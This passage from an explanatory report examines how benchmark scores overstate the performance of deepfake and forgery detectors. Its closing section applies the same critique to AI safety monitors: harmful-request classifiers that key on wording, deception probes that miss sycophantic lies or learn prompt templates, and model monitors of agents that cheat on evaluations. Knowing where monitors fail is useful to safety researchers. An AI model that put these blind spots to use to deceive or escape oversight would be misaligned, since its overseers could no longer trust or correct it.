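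The formula was too pessimistic every time. Like the first imaginary detector, this one probably recognises some fakes with near certainty and mistakes many others for real. The video result is also imprecise because the test has only 429 real clips. A 1% false positive rate allows only four false alarms, so the threshold depends on a handful of unusual clips.

### One fake in a thousand

Take 100,000 items, of which 100 are fake, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. (With bell curves, its AUC would be 0.98.) It raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones. The share of alarms that are right, which is the detector's precision, is:

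90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The detector's error rates stay the same in every row of the next table. Only the number of fakes changes.

| Fakes among 100,000 items | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Many benchmarks resemble the top row. A company could truthfully report 95% precision on one of them, but 98% of the alarms would be false for a customer whose files resemble the bottom row.

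A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more fakes. If it flagged only 0.1% of real items, it would produce about 43 true alarms and 100 false ones, according to the bell-curve formula. It would miss more than half of the fakes, and most of its alarms would still be false.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. At the original threshold, human reviewers could find 90 of the 100 fakes by checking 5,085 items instead of all 100,000. But a platform that automatically removed every flagged item would take down 4,995 authentic ones.

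### Thresholds that move

Researchers need the test labels to find the threshold for an equal error rate, and AUC doesn't specify a threshold. Even the share of fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate usually depends on a threshold that researchers chose afterwards from the test scores. A user has to choose a threshold in advance, using other files.

In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) grouped their tests by which of six collections the real photographs came from, and plotted each detector's balanced accuracy against its threshold. For the competing detectors in the plot, the best threshold changed from one collection to another, so a setting that worked well on one could work poorly on the next. Only the team's own detector had best thresholds that were close together across the collections.

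That detector is trained without fakes. It uses a compression program, trained on real photographs, to predict a picture's pixels, then compares the number of bits needed to store the picture with the number predicted by the program. The team warns that the method may fail on heavily compressed or resized photographs, so its threshold might not stay stable on social media.

A detector can rank files almost perfectly and still have a badly placed threshold. On AI-GenBench, Miyachi and Uys's image detector had an AUC of 0.980 for LaMa, a program that fills in part of a picture, but it detected only 41% of LaMa's fakes at the default threshold of 0.5. The researchers suggest that these fakes score close to the threshold because most of each picture is authentic.

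Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, measured how much accuracy a better threshold could recover. They left nine detectors unchanged and moved only the threshold, using 100 images from the test data. These are the average accuracies of four of the detectors on GenImage:

| Detector | Default threshold | Threshold from 100 labelled images | Threshold from 100 unlabelled images |
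|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 81.8% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Effort | 91.4% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| LNP | 74.8% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| CNNSpot | 69.4% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

Most of RINE's errors on unfamiliar generators evidently came from its threshold. Adjusting the threshold helped CNNSpot less because on several generators it could barely rank fakes above real images, which no threshold can fix.

The unlabelled version depends on the benchmark's mix of real and fake images, though it looks more practical. Its basic form sets the threshold at the average score, which lies between the scores of the real and fake images when half the images are fake. If only one image in 1,000 were fake, the average would lie among the real images' scores, and the detector might flag around half of the real images. The full method also weights the scores, but its tests used roughly balanced data.

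Most users have plenty of real files, so they could set the threshold from those alone. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tried this with three collections of real images. On one new set of generated images, a threshold chosen on labelled public data caught 17.8% of the fakes. The three new thresholds caught between 25.6% and 39.0% and flagged at most 1.9% of real images. But one of the three raised the false positive rate on internet images from 2.5% to 7.6%.

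A detector's false positive rate on one collection may not hold on the next. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set the thresholds of eight detectors of AI-written text so that each flagged at most 5% of human texts in one collection. With the same thresholds, the detectors flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human texts on another benchmark. Image detectors can have a similar problem. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found that even mild processing of the images made detectors much worse, largely because they flagged more real pictures.

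### A high F1 from calling everything fake

Many papers report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of fakes caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives don't appear in the formula, so a detector gets no direct credit for passing real files. If a share *p* of the test files is fake, a program that calls everything fake has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*:

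F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.67 on a balanced test and 0.88 on *VendorBench-100*, where 79 of the 100 images are fake. It falls to 0.002 when one item in 1,000 is fake.

Deshmukh and colleagues found detectors that come close to this strategy. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, flagged 71 of the 79 fakes and all 21 real images, for an F1 of 0.83. TruthScan, a commercial service, flagged only 28 fakes but no real images, for an F1 of 0.52. Anyone comparing the two by F1 would choose GLM-5.2, although its AUC was 0.47 and TruthScan's was 0.92. TruthScan missed so many fakes mainly because its threshold was too strict for these images.

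Neural Defend's product came first on this benchmark, and Selvarajan and colleagues' paper lists the benchmark's first author as affiliated with the company. That affiliation is a reason to want an independent test before relying on the ranking, though it doesn't affect how F1 is calculated.

### Files without a score

Some detectors can't process every file. A face detector may find no face, or a video may be too long. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* scores each detector only on the files it could process, so two scores in the same table may come from different sets of files.

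Suppose a test has 500 fakes and 500 real files, and a detector returns no answer for 150 of the fakes and 50 of the real files. It is right on 760 of the other 800, so its published accuracy is 95%. A platform still has to do something with the remaining 200. If it lets them through as authentic, it will be right about 50 and wrong about 150, and its overall accuracy will be:

(760 + 50) / 1,000 = 81%

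The missing files are rarely a random sample. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) describes quality limits that would have removed 246 videos, about 38% of the dataset, including all 28 videos of one type of scene, an angry person walking down a hall. The researchers worried that such limits would restrict their findings to static scenes with easily tracked faces.

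A detector may also skip a video when it is unsure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026), letting a detector skip 10% of the Celeb-DF v2 videos raised its AUC from 0.957 to 0.979, which about halved the share of fake-real pairs it ranked in the wrong order. Skipping is useful if a person checks the skipped videos, but the higher AUC isn't comparable with that of a detector that scored every video.

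Test files can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the detector. Selvarajan and colleagues could not obtain 53,140 of the 714,156 test images listed for the benchmark WildFake, and another 81 would not open. They state that their 99.92% accuracy covers only the remaining images. The unavailable images came from one source of real pictures, so their absence mainly makes the false positive rate uncertain.

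### When a score of 0.9 means 90%

Many detectors present their score as a probability. A detector is calibrated if this is literally true, so that 90% of the files with a score of 0.9 are fake. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the files into bins by score and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (files in bin / all files) × |share that is fake − average score|

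Calibration depends on the base rate. On a balanced test, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the file is fake. If only one file in 1,000 is fake in actual use, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, even if the fakes and real files look exactly as they did in the test.

New generators can also make a detector's probabilities unreliable. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) tested three face-swap detectors on about 20 generators each. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.02 to 0.58 and had a strong negative correlation with AUC. Biswas then fitted a correction to one detector's scores, using six generators from the face-swap family familiar to that detector, and applied it unchanged to new frames from all 21 generators. Average ECE was 0.033 on generators where AUC was above 0.85, all of which had been used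 in the fitting, and 0.451 on those where AUC was below 0.60. Users would therefore get the most misleading probabilities on the fakes that the detector recognises worst.

About 100 labelled frames from a new generator were enough to repair the detector's calibration, but recalibration doesn't make it any better at telling fake frames from real ones. About 83% of the test frames were fake, so a program that gave every frame a score of 0.83 would be perfectly calibrated even though it couldn't tell them apart.

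Calibration error can also be miscalculated. An earlier version of Biswas's study wrongly reported that even labelled frames did not repair calibration at low AUCs. The software had put tied scores into bins in file order, and the files were sorted by label, so most bins held only real or only fake frames. In one case it reported an expected calibration error of 0.268 when the correct value was 0.008.

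AUC predicts calibration less closely across datasets. Miyachi and Uys's image detector had an ECE of 0.479 on the Sumsub benchmark, where its AUC was 0.872. Their video detector had an ECE of only 0.083 on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, despite a lower AUC of 0.822. Calibration should therefore be measured separately, on files like those the user will see.

### What a usable report contains

A report of results lets a reader estimate errors in use if it gives:

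- The threshold, how the researchers chose it, and evidence that they fixed it before seeing the test scores.
- The number of true and false positives and negatives at that threshold, separately for each generator and each source of real files.
- The share of fakes caught at a false positive rate that the intended user could tolerate, with the uncertainty in both rates. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* unrelated real files, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes around 3,000 real files without a single false alarm.
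- The precision at the base rate expected in use, not just at the benchmark's.
- The number of real and fake files that received no score, and the results when they count as whatever the user would do with them.
- A calibration curve and the base rate behind it, if the detector presents its scores as probabilities.

*Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) follows the first of these rules. It sets its thresholds on clean validation images, including one with a false positive rate of about 1%, and keeps them fixed when it compresses, blurs or shrinks the test images. Miyachi and Uys report more of the other items than most, but they use the test data to set the thresholds for their results at a 1% false positive rate. Selvarajan and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold in advance, testing later on new files and checking calibration. They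 do none of these in their own paper, and they say they have no evidence that anyone chose its threshold of 0.5 before seeing the benchmarks.

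## Why flawed benchmarks stayed in use

Cattaneo and Roscigno published evidence of compression artefacts in CASIA in 2014, but new papers were still reporting results on it in 2026. One reason is that abandoning a standard benchmark benefits the whole field but disadvantages only the team that does it.

### How a dataset becomes the standard

Suppose 20 methods have published scores on one dataset, and none of the teams released its code. A new team that uses the same dataset can copy the 20 scores into a table and add its own. To make the same comparison on a better dataset, it would have to reimplement all 20 methods. At two weeks each, this would take 40 weeks, and readers might still suspect that it had implemented its rivals' methods badly. If the team stays with the old dataset, the next team would lose 21 comparable scores by switching.

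The 2021 replication of forgery detectors covered only five methods, but the team still could not find out why two of its rewritten versions scored lower than the published results, because it did not have the original code for any of the five.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how concentrated machine learning research is on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the datasets they use. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. If *n* datasets have *x*₁ to *xₙ* uses, with a mean of *x̄*, it is:

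G = n / (n − 1) × sum over all i and j of |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The median coefficient across tasks in 2020 was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset had 68 uses and the other four had eight each. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

Researchers had alternatives. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of the use. Across all tasks, datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

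These figures measure popularity, not quality. Koch and colleagues accept that researchers in a field have to concentrate on a benchmark to some extent, if only to find out whether it is any good.

### CASIA after 2014

CASIA quickly became a standard. Dong, Wang and Tan formally described the collection in *CASIA Image Tampering Detection Evaluation Database* (2013). A year later, Cattaneo and Roscigno called it the "de facto standard" in the same abstract that reported its artefacts.

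Recent papers still use CASIA as a benchmark. *Training-Free In-Context Forensic Chain for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2025) includes version 1 among its "widely used" test sets and follows the protocol of earlier work to keep the comparison fair. *Learning and Comparing Local Traces for Weakly Supervised Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) trains on version 2 and uses version 1 to test robustness to compression, noise and blur. These examples show that CASIA is still used, but not whether the 2014 warning reduced its use. Determining that would require yearly counts of the forgery papers that used it and those that did not.

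The way researchers use CASIA has changed, however. The early scores near 100% came from training and testing on the same version. *OCBI*, from November 2026, trains on version 2 but tests on version 1 and four other collections. It also has a different task, which is to outline the altered region of a picture. Its training and validation lists have 4,865 and 258 entries, and together these equal the number of tampered images in version 2:

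4,865 + 258 = 5,123

The method is evidently trained only on tampered pictures, so it can't benefit from a mark that distinguishes whole authentic files from whole tampered ones, though it could still benefit from one that distinguishes the pasted region from its surroundings. The test also seems to include no authentic photographs from CASIA version 1, COVERAGE or Columbia, since its lists for them have 920, 100 and 180 entries and those collections contain 921, 100 and 180 tampered images. These parts of the test therefore can't show how often the method would find a forgery where there is none.

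Cattaneo and Roscigno could publish a warning about someone else's dataset but not withdraw it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) calls a dataset deprecated if it remains public but people should no longer use it in practice, and gives the Boston house prices dataset as an example. Even withdrawal may not stop researchers from using a dataset. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that went offline in June 2019 after press coverage, yet researchers could still download it and were still using it in publications.

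Researchers have tended to use harder datasets alongside CASIA rather than in place of it. *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) introduced one, CIMD, because leading methods already did well on the mainstream datasets. The training-free method from 2025 was tested on CIMD, but also on CASIA, Columbia and three others.

Shared software makes it easier to run old methods on new data, but it can also make an old dataset the default. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (2026) compares its method with the best existing ones using a standard training recipe from the software package IMDL-BenCo. The recipe includes CASIA version 2, and the comparison also tests on version 1.

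### The cost of realistic fakes

A replacement for CASIA needs convincing forgeries with reliable labels, and these are expensive to produce. Bammey and colleagues describe making them by hand as "painful and often biased". Facebook paid thousands of actors for its Deepfake Detection Challenge.

*Webly-Supervised Image Manipulation Localization via Category-Aware Auto-Annotation* (2025) criticises CASIA for its small, blurred pictures and outdated forgeries. It offers 246,212 forgeries that people made by hand and posted on the web, about 120 times as many as in IMD2020, an earlier handmade collection. A program marks the altered regions, so the labels cost much less than manual ones but may contain the program's mistakes. Many such pictures come from online editing contests and may differ from pictures made to deceive.

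### Choosing what to report

Having more datasets and measures gives authors more freedom to choose a flattering combination. *Analysing Statistical methods for Automatic Detection of Image Forgery* tested five methods that all had published scores on CASIA version 1, and four of them also had scores on version 2. None of the published results that the team tried to reproduce were on COVERAGE, and all five methods did worse than guessing when the team tested them on it. But the team had picked methods that used common datasets and reported nearly perfect accuracy, so the five are not a fair sample of the field.

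*Impostor* (2026) shows how much the choice of dataset can affect a detector's measured accuracy. The detector FakeShield is 92.0% accurate on CASIA version 1, 57.7% on the AI-edited pictures in AutoSplice, and 100% on CocoGlide. The CocoGlide score is the least informative because that dataset is listed with 512 fakes and no real images.

The choice of measure can also change a ranking. These are six of the nine entries on a leaderboard for CASIA version 1, HyperAI's *Image Manipulation Detection On Casia V1*:

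| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net v2 | 0.942 | 0.838 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.932 | 0.528 |
| Late Fusion | 0.930 | 0.860 |
| Early Fusion | 0.929 | 0.845 |
| TruFor | 0.916 | 0.813 |
| SPAN | 0.480 | 0.112 |

MVSS-Net ranks second by AUC but fifth by balanced accuracy, where it barely outperforms a program that always gives the same answer. The MVSS-Net paper could truthfully report either result.

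The SPAN entry has stayed on the leaderboard even though its balanced accuracy and AUC can't both be right if they come from the same test. A balanced accuracy of 0.112 means that the share of fakes caught and the share of real images passed add up to 0.224. A fake can score higher than a real image only if the fake is above the threshold or the real image is at or below it. At most 22.4% of fake-real pairs can meet either condition, so the AUC, which measures how often the fake scores higher, can't exceed 0.224.

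None of this proves that anyone chose a dataset or measure to mislead. A team may simply use the same datasets and measures as earlier papers, which also makes its results comparable to theirs.

### Rewards for a higher score

Torralba and Efros wrote in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that it had become virtually impossible to publish an object recognition paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, without a quantitative evaluation. They saw this as progress, but worried that a completely new approach would at first lose to older methods that researchers had spent years tuning. They also thought the field cared too much about winning. In one 2010 competition, a statistical test found no significant difference among the top eight entries. Torralba and Efros suggested treating benchmark scores as a sanity check instead.

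Koch and colleagues similarly argue that researchers have an incentive to choose whatever designs raise their benchmark scores, while careful work on datasets earns less credit. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper examines reviewers' decisions. Giving reviewers the same forensic paper with different scores and comparing their verdicts would provide more direct evidence.

Companies have a commercial reason to use familiar benchmarks. Koch and colleagues note that industry takes an established benchmark as a sign that a model will work as well in practice as on the test. Neural Defend was still reporting a GenImage score in 2026, two years after Grommelt and colleagues described the flaw in the benchmark's file formats. A customer who recognises the benchmark's name may not know about the flaw, and a company that reported only a lower score on a harder test would look worse than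 its competitors.

### Holding the test data back

Torralba and Efros call it "creeping overfitting" when algorithms gradually adapt to a popular dataset's quirks. They recommend changing the dataset regularly, or keeping the test set secret and limiting how often each team can be scored on it. The PASCAL object recognition competition tried the first remedy from 2005 to 2007 and the second from 2008.

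NIST took the second approach in the evaluations it ran for DARPA's Media Forensics programme. Participants received labelled development sets, but NIST withheld the labels for the evaluation sets, so teams could not use the final test to choose a threshold or their best model.

Papers that used NIST's public files were not scored on a hidden test. The 2021 replication, for example, trained and tested its methods on a NIST development set. NIST16, the early collection with near-identical pictures, also became an open benchmark. A paper can therefore report a good "NIST" score that did not come from a hidden test.

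Secrecy prevents tuning to particular answers, but it doesn't remove shortcuts present in both the public and the hidden files. A detector that relies on file format, for example, will still score well if the organisers prepared both sets the same way. Comparing the same systems' scores on NIST's development and evaluation sets would help show how much tuning the secrecy prevented, if the two sets were equally difficult.

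### The same habits in other fields

A decade before the 2021 replication, Torralba and Efros showed that object recognition had a similar problem. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. When they used five datasets and cropped the pictures to show only cars, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so the datasets evidently differed in more than their choice of subjects.

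Classifiers trained to recognise cars on one of six datasets had a mean average precision of 53.4% on that dataset's own test images and 27.5% on the other datasets. But classifiers trained to recognise people on PASCAL or ImageNet did better on average on the other datasets, because two of those were easy. A cross-dataset score therefore depends on how difficult the new dataset is as well as how well the detector transfers.

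Network security had a comparable history. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning was so rarely used to detect intrusions in practice despite a large research literature. One reason they gave was a shortage of good public data, since real network traffic is private. The best-known public dataset was a DARPA-sponsored simulation from the late 1990s, which they considered too old for current research.

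In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table shows how many papers had each pitfall fully present and did not acknowledge it, with parallels from media forensics.

| Pitfall | Papers | Parallel in media forensics |
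|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 18 | All the real speech comes from one studio corpus |
| Data snooping | 17 | Frames from one video are in both training and test sets |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | 14 | No test on media in circulation |
| Unsuitable measures | 10 | Accuracy on a test that is mostly fakes |
| Spurious correlations | 6 | Opening silence predicts the label |
| Weak baselines | 6 | No comparison with a linear probe |
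| Unsuitable threat model | 5 | No test against a forger who hides the traces |
| Inaccurate labels | 3 | Unchecked web pictures count as authentic |
| Biased choice of settings | 3 | The threshold comes from the test scores |
| Base rate fallacy | 3 | Precision on a balanced test is taken as precision in use |

If pitfalls that were only partly present are included, every paper had at least three, 90% had sampling bias, and 73% had data snooping. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

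Arp and colleagues also showed how sampling bias affects detectors of malicious Android apps. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones, either from Chinese app stores or from Google's. A detector called DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malicious apps from the Chinese stores but only 84.6% of those from Google's. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where the apps came from. The problem barely showed in the detector's accuracy, which fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

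Incentives may be only part of the explanation. Some flawed tests probably survive because researchers do not recognise the flaw. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and most agreed that researchers were not sufficiently aware of them. When asked whether data snooping was easy to avoid, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed.

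### What benchmarks achieved

Without shared datasets, researchers would find it harder to tell which methods work at all. Macfarlane and Leimich's *Exploring Dataset Diversity for GenAI Image Tampering Localisation in Digital Forensics* describes this problem for pictures partly repainted by AI, where the lack of standard datasets makes methods difficult to compare. Shared datasets also let researchers with little money take part, since a richer institution has already paid for the data.

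Researchers used benchmarks to find many of the failures that critics now cite. The 2021 replication needed public collections such as COVERAGE to test methods that did well on CASIA. ASVspoof's organisers investigated the silence cue and then repaired a later evaluation set. Many detectors improved with retraining, so poor results on new fakes were often due to old training data rather than a permanent limit.

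Repairing a benchmark helps only if researchers adopt the repaired version, and the original files usually remain available. Torralba and Efros described a "vicious cycle" in object recognition, in which researchers built each new dataset in response to the biases of the last but often reproduced much the same biases in another form.

### Two readings of the record

High benchmark scores followed by failures elsewhere could mean that researchers overstated their progress. They could also mean that detectors really did learn to recognise the fakes of their time and that generators then changed. Three kinds of test would help to separate these explanations:

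| Test | If the score was overstated | If generators moved on |
|---|---|---|
| New fakes from the old generators, with real files from new sources | Score falls | Score holds |
| The benchmark's own files without the suspected shortcut | Score falls | Score holds |
| Fakes from new generators, prepared exactly like the old ones | Score may hold, because the shortcut is still there | Score falls |

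For edited photographs, the evidence favours the first explanation. The methods trained on CASIA did badly on the Columbia colour splices from 2006 and the MICC collections from 2011. Those forgeries were older than the 2013 paper describing CASIA, so better forgery tools can't explain the failure. For synthetic speech, trimming the silence from the ASVspoof 2019 recordings greatly increased the detectors' errors, even though the generators were the same.

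Generated images provide better evidence for the second explanation. If unfamiliar real photographs had been the main reason detectors got worse on images from X between 2023 and 2025, the detectors' false positive rates should have changed more than they did. But the experiments on GenImage showed that shortcuts had distorted some of the earlier scores, so both explanations can be true of the same detector.

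A long-running test could measure the effect of a new dataset separately from the effect of new generators. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.99 on its benchmark, 0.80 on new fakes from the same generators with newly collected real files, and 0.70 when new generators then replace the old ones and nothing else changes. The new dataset would account for a loss of 0.19 and the new generators for another 0.10. Researchers can still make new fakes with openly available generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. For commercial services that retire old versions, they would have to set aside enough unpublished fakes while each version was still available.

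## AI safety monitors tested on known kinds of misbehaviour

An AI safety monitor is a classifier or model that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity for misuse or misbehaviour. Like a forgery detector, it usually gives each item a score, and the system blocks items above a threshold or sends them to a reviewer. Developers can train and test a monitor only on the examples of misbehaviour they already have, and the builders of forgery benchmarks face the same difficulty with forgeries.

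### Three kinds of monitor

A classifier of harmful requests predicts whether a user is asking for help with something dangerous. Some classifiers take the text itself as input, while others use the internal activity of the language model that receives it. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which a small classifier can use as input. This kind of monitor needs very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

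A deception probe is a linear probe that scores the likelihood that a model is being deceptive, usually from the model's activations during its reply. Researchers have few natural examples of deception, so they produce their own. They may instruct a model to answer honestly in one run and dishonestly in another, or give it a character to play.

The third kind of monitor is a language model that reads what another model does and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers now typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. The labels used to test these monitors often come from people who have read the transcripts. For example, AISI built a monitor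 to find cheating in its own evaluations and estimated how much it missed by running it on cases that staff had found by hand. This estimate excludes cheating too subtle for staff to notice, and AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

| Monitor | What goes in | What comes out | Where labelled examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of harmful requests | A user's request, or the model's activations while reading it | A score or verdict for the request | Lists of harmful questions, and ordinary requests |
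| Deception probe | The model's activations while answering | A score for the reply | Instructions to lie or be honest, role-play, true and false statements |
| Model that reads another model | Actions, written reasoning or both | A verdict on the transcript | Incidents found by hand, staged scenarios |

### Classifiers of harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested classifiers that use a language model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a support vector machine on the last-layer activations of each request's last token, and did this for seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

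In the same-dataset tests, the team combined a collection of harmful requests with a collection of harmless ones and set aside 20% of the requests for testing. Accuracy was above 98%, as in earlier studies. For the cross-dataset tests, they trained on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on harmless requests from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows six of the 14 combinations of model and training set.

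| Model | Harmful training set | Same-dataset accuracy | Dolly flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
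| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

None of the 14 combinations caught more than 30.5% of the harmful HarmBench requests. In nine of them, the classifier flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly requests than of the HarmBench ones. A badly placed threshold can't easily explain this, because if that were the only problem, harmful requests would still tend to score higher than harmless ones.

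Wang and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were relying on a shortcut. To test this, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier that recognised harm should have treated the new versions as harmless, but the classifiers flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the model and the training data.

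The team then had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless versions, keeping the meaning but changing the sentence patterns. Most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model | Collection | Flagged after word swap | Flagged after word swap and rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
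| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The classifiers had evidently learned the phrasing used in the collections of harmful requests. They also responded to single words. XSTest contains harmless questions that use alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, and the classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of them.

This is the same type of shortcut as the file formats in GenImage. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, each with its own style, and the style predicted the label. In the rephrasing test, however, GPT-4o may have changed more than the sentence patterns. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would help to address this. If the classifiers then let those requests through, they must depend heavily on wording.

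A program that only counted words and short word sequences did nearly as well in the same-dataset tests. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of collections. Doing well on these benchmarks therefore requires little understanding of harm, though this result alone doesn't prove that the classifiers used the same cues. Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference to the failures on new data.

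When the team asked three of the language models themselves whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the harmful requests and 99.8% of the harmless ones. The models apparently contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, but the classifier could fit its training data without using it. However, the requests came from well-known public collections, so the models may have seen them during training, which would be a form of leakage.

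Two other possible faults remain unmeasured. Some of the failures may come from kinds of harm missing from the training set (an unseen family). Randomly splitting a single collection can also put near-identical requests in both the training and test sets, which could have raised the same-dataset scores.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) turns the cross-dataset test into a routine for classifiers of prompt attacks, which are inputs meant to make a model break its rules. With *K* datasets, it trains *K* classifiers, each on all the datasets except one, and scores each classifier on the dataset it has not seen:

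score for dataset i = performance on dataset i after training on all the others

The paper then compares the results with ordinary cross-validation, which pools the datasets and splits them at random, so part of every dataset ends up in training. A classifier can then learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from and predict that dataset's usual label, which doesn't help with a dataset it has never seen. Researchers in other areas already held out whole datasets, but according to the paper, nobody had done so for prompt attacks.

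The paper also compares holding out a dataset with holding out a whole category of attack. Holding out a category tests performance on an unseen family, but if a dataset covers several categories, its style stays in the training data through the others. Holding out the dataset removes its style, its near-duplicates and any attacks found only there. The resulting drop in score combines the effects of shortcuts, leakage and unseen families, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

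### Deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced the deception probe that many later studies use for comparison. The probe is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, and it is trained on activations recorded under contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. One test stages a case of insider trading, in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it an opportunity to lie. This is a harder test than setting aside some of the training examples, because the deception arises in a different way from those in the training data.

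Probes of this design can do well, but Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report failures even in simple situations, including spurious correlations and false alarms on honest replies. Their search for a better universal probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by up to 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because it depends on choosing probes after seeing the results, though tests on synthetic data suggested that a user who knew the type of deception in advance could reach it.

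The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which types of deception it is worried about and use a probe for each. This would help with known types, but it is unclear whether the probes would detect a type that nobody listed.

In *Rift* (2026), a probe for detecting false answers may have relied on a shortcut. The paper collected honest and false answers from a small language model about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject had an AUC of 1.0 on both of the others. However, every false answer followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so a program that searched for the invitation would also have had an AUC of 1.0. Changing the subject while keeping the template is like testing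 a GenImage detector on a new generator whose fakes are still all PNGs. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests training on one form of deception and testing on another.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a different fault, which was failure on unseen families of falsehood. It trained probes on several kinds of truth and falsehood in Llama 3.3 70B, and each had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies. Probes from earlier studies missed the same two types. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on more ordinary kinds of falsehood. The cue it had learned was evidently reversed in the new data, as happened to some speech detectors on In-the-Wild.

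Probes trained on all the types of misbehaviour together scored highly on each one. The activations therefore contained a signal common to all the types, which the narrow probes had not learned. This result supports using varied training data, as the AI-GenBench experiments did, but a probe trained on every type in the study has not been tested on a new one.

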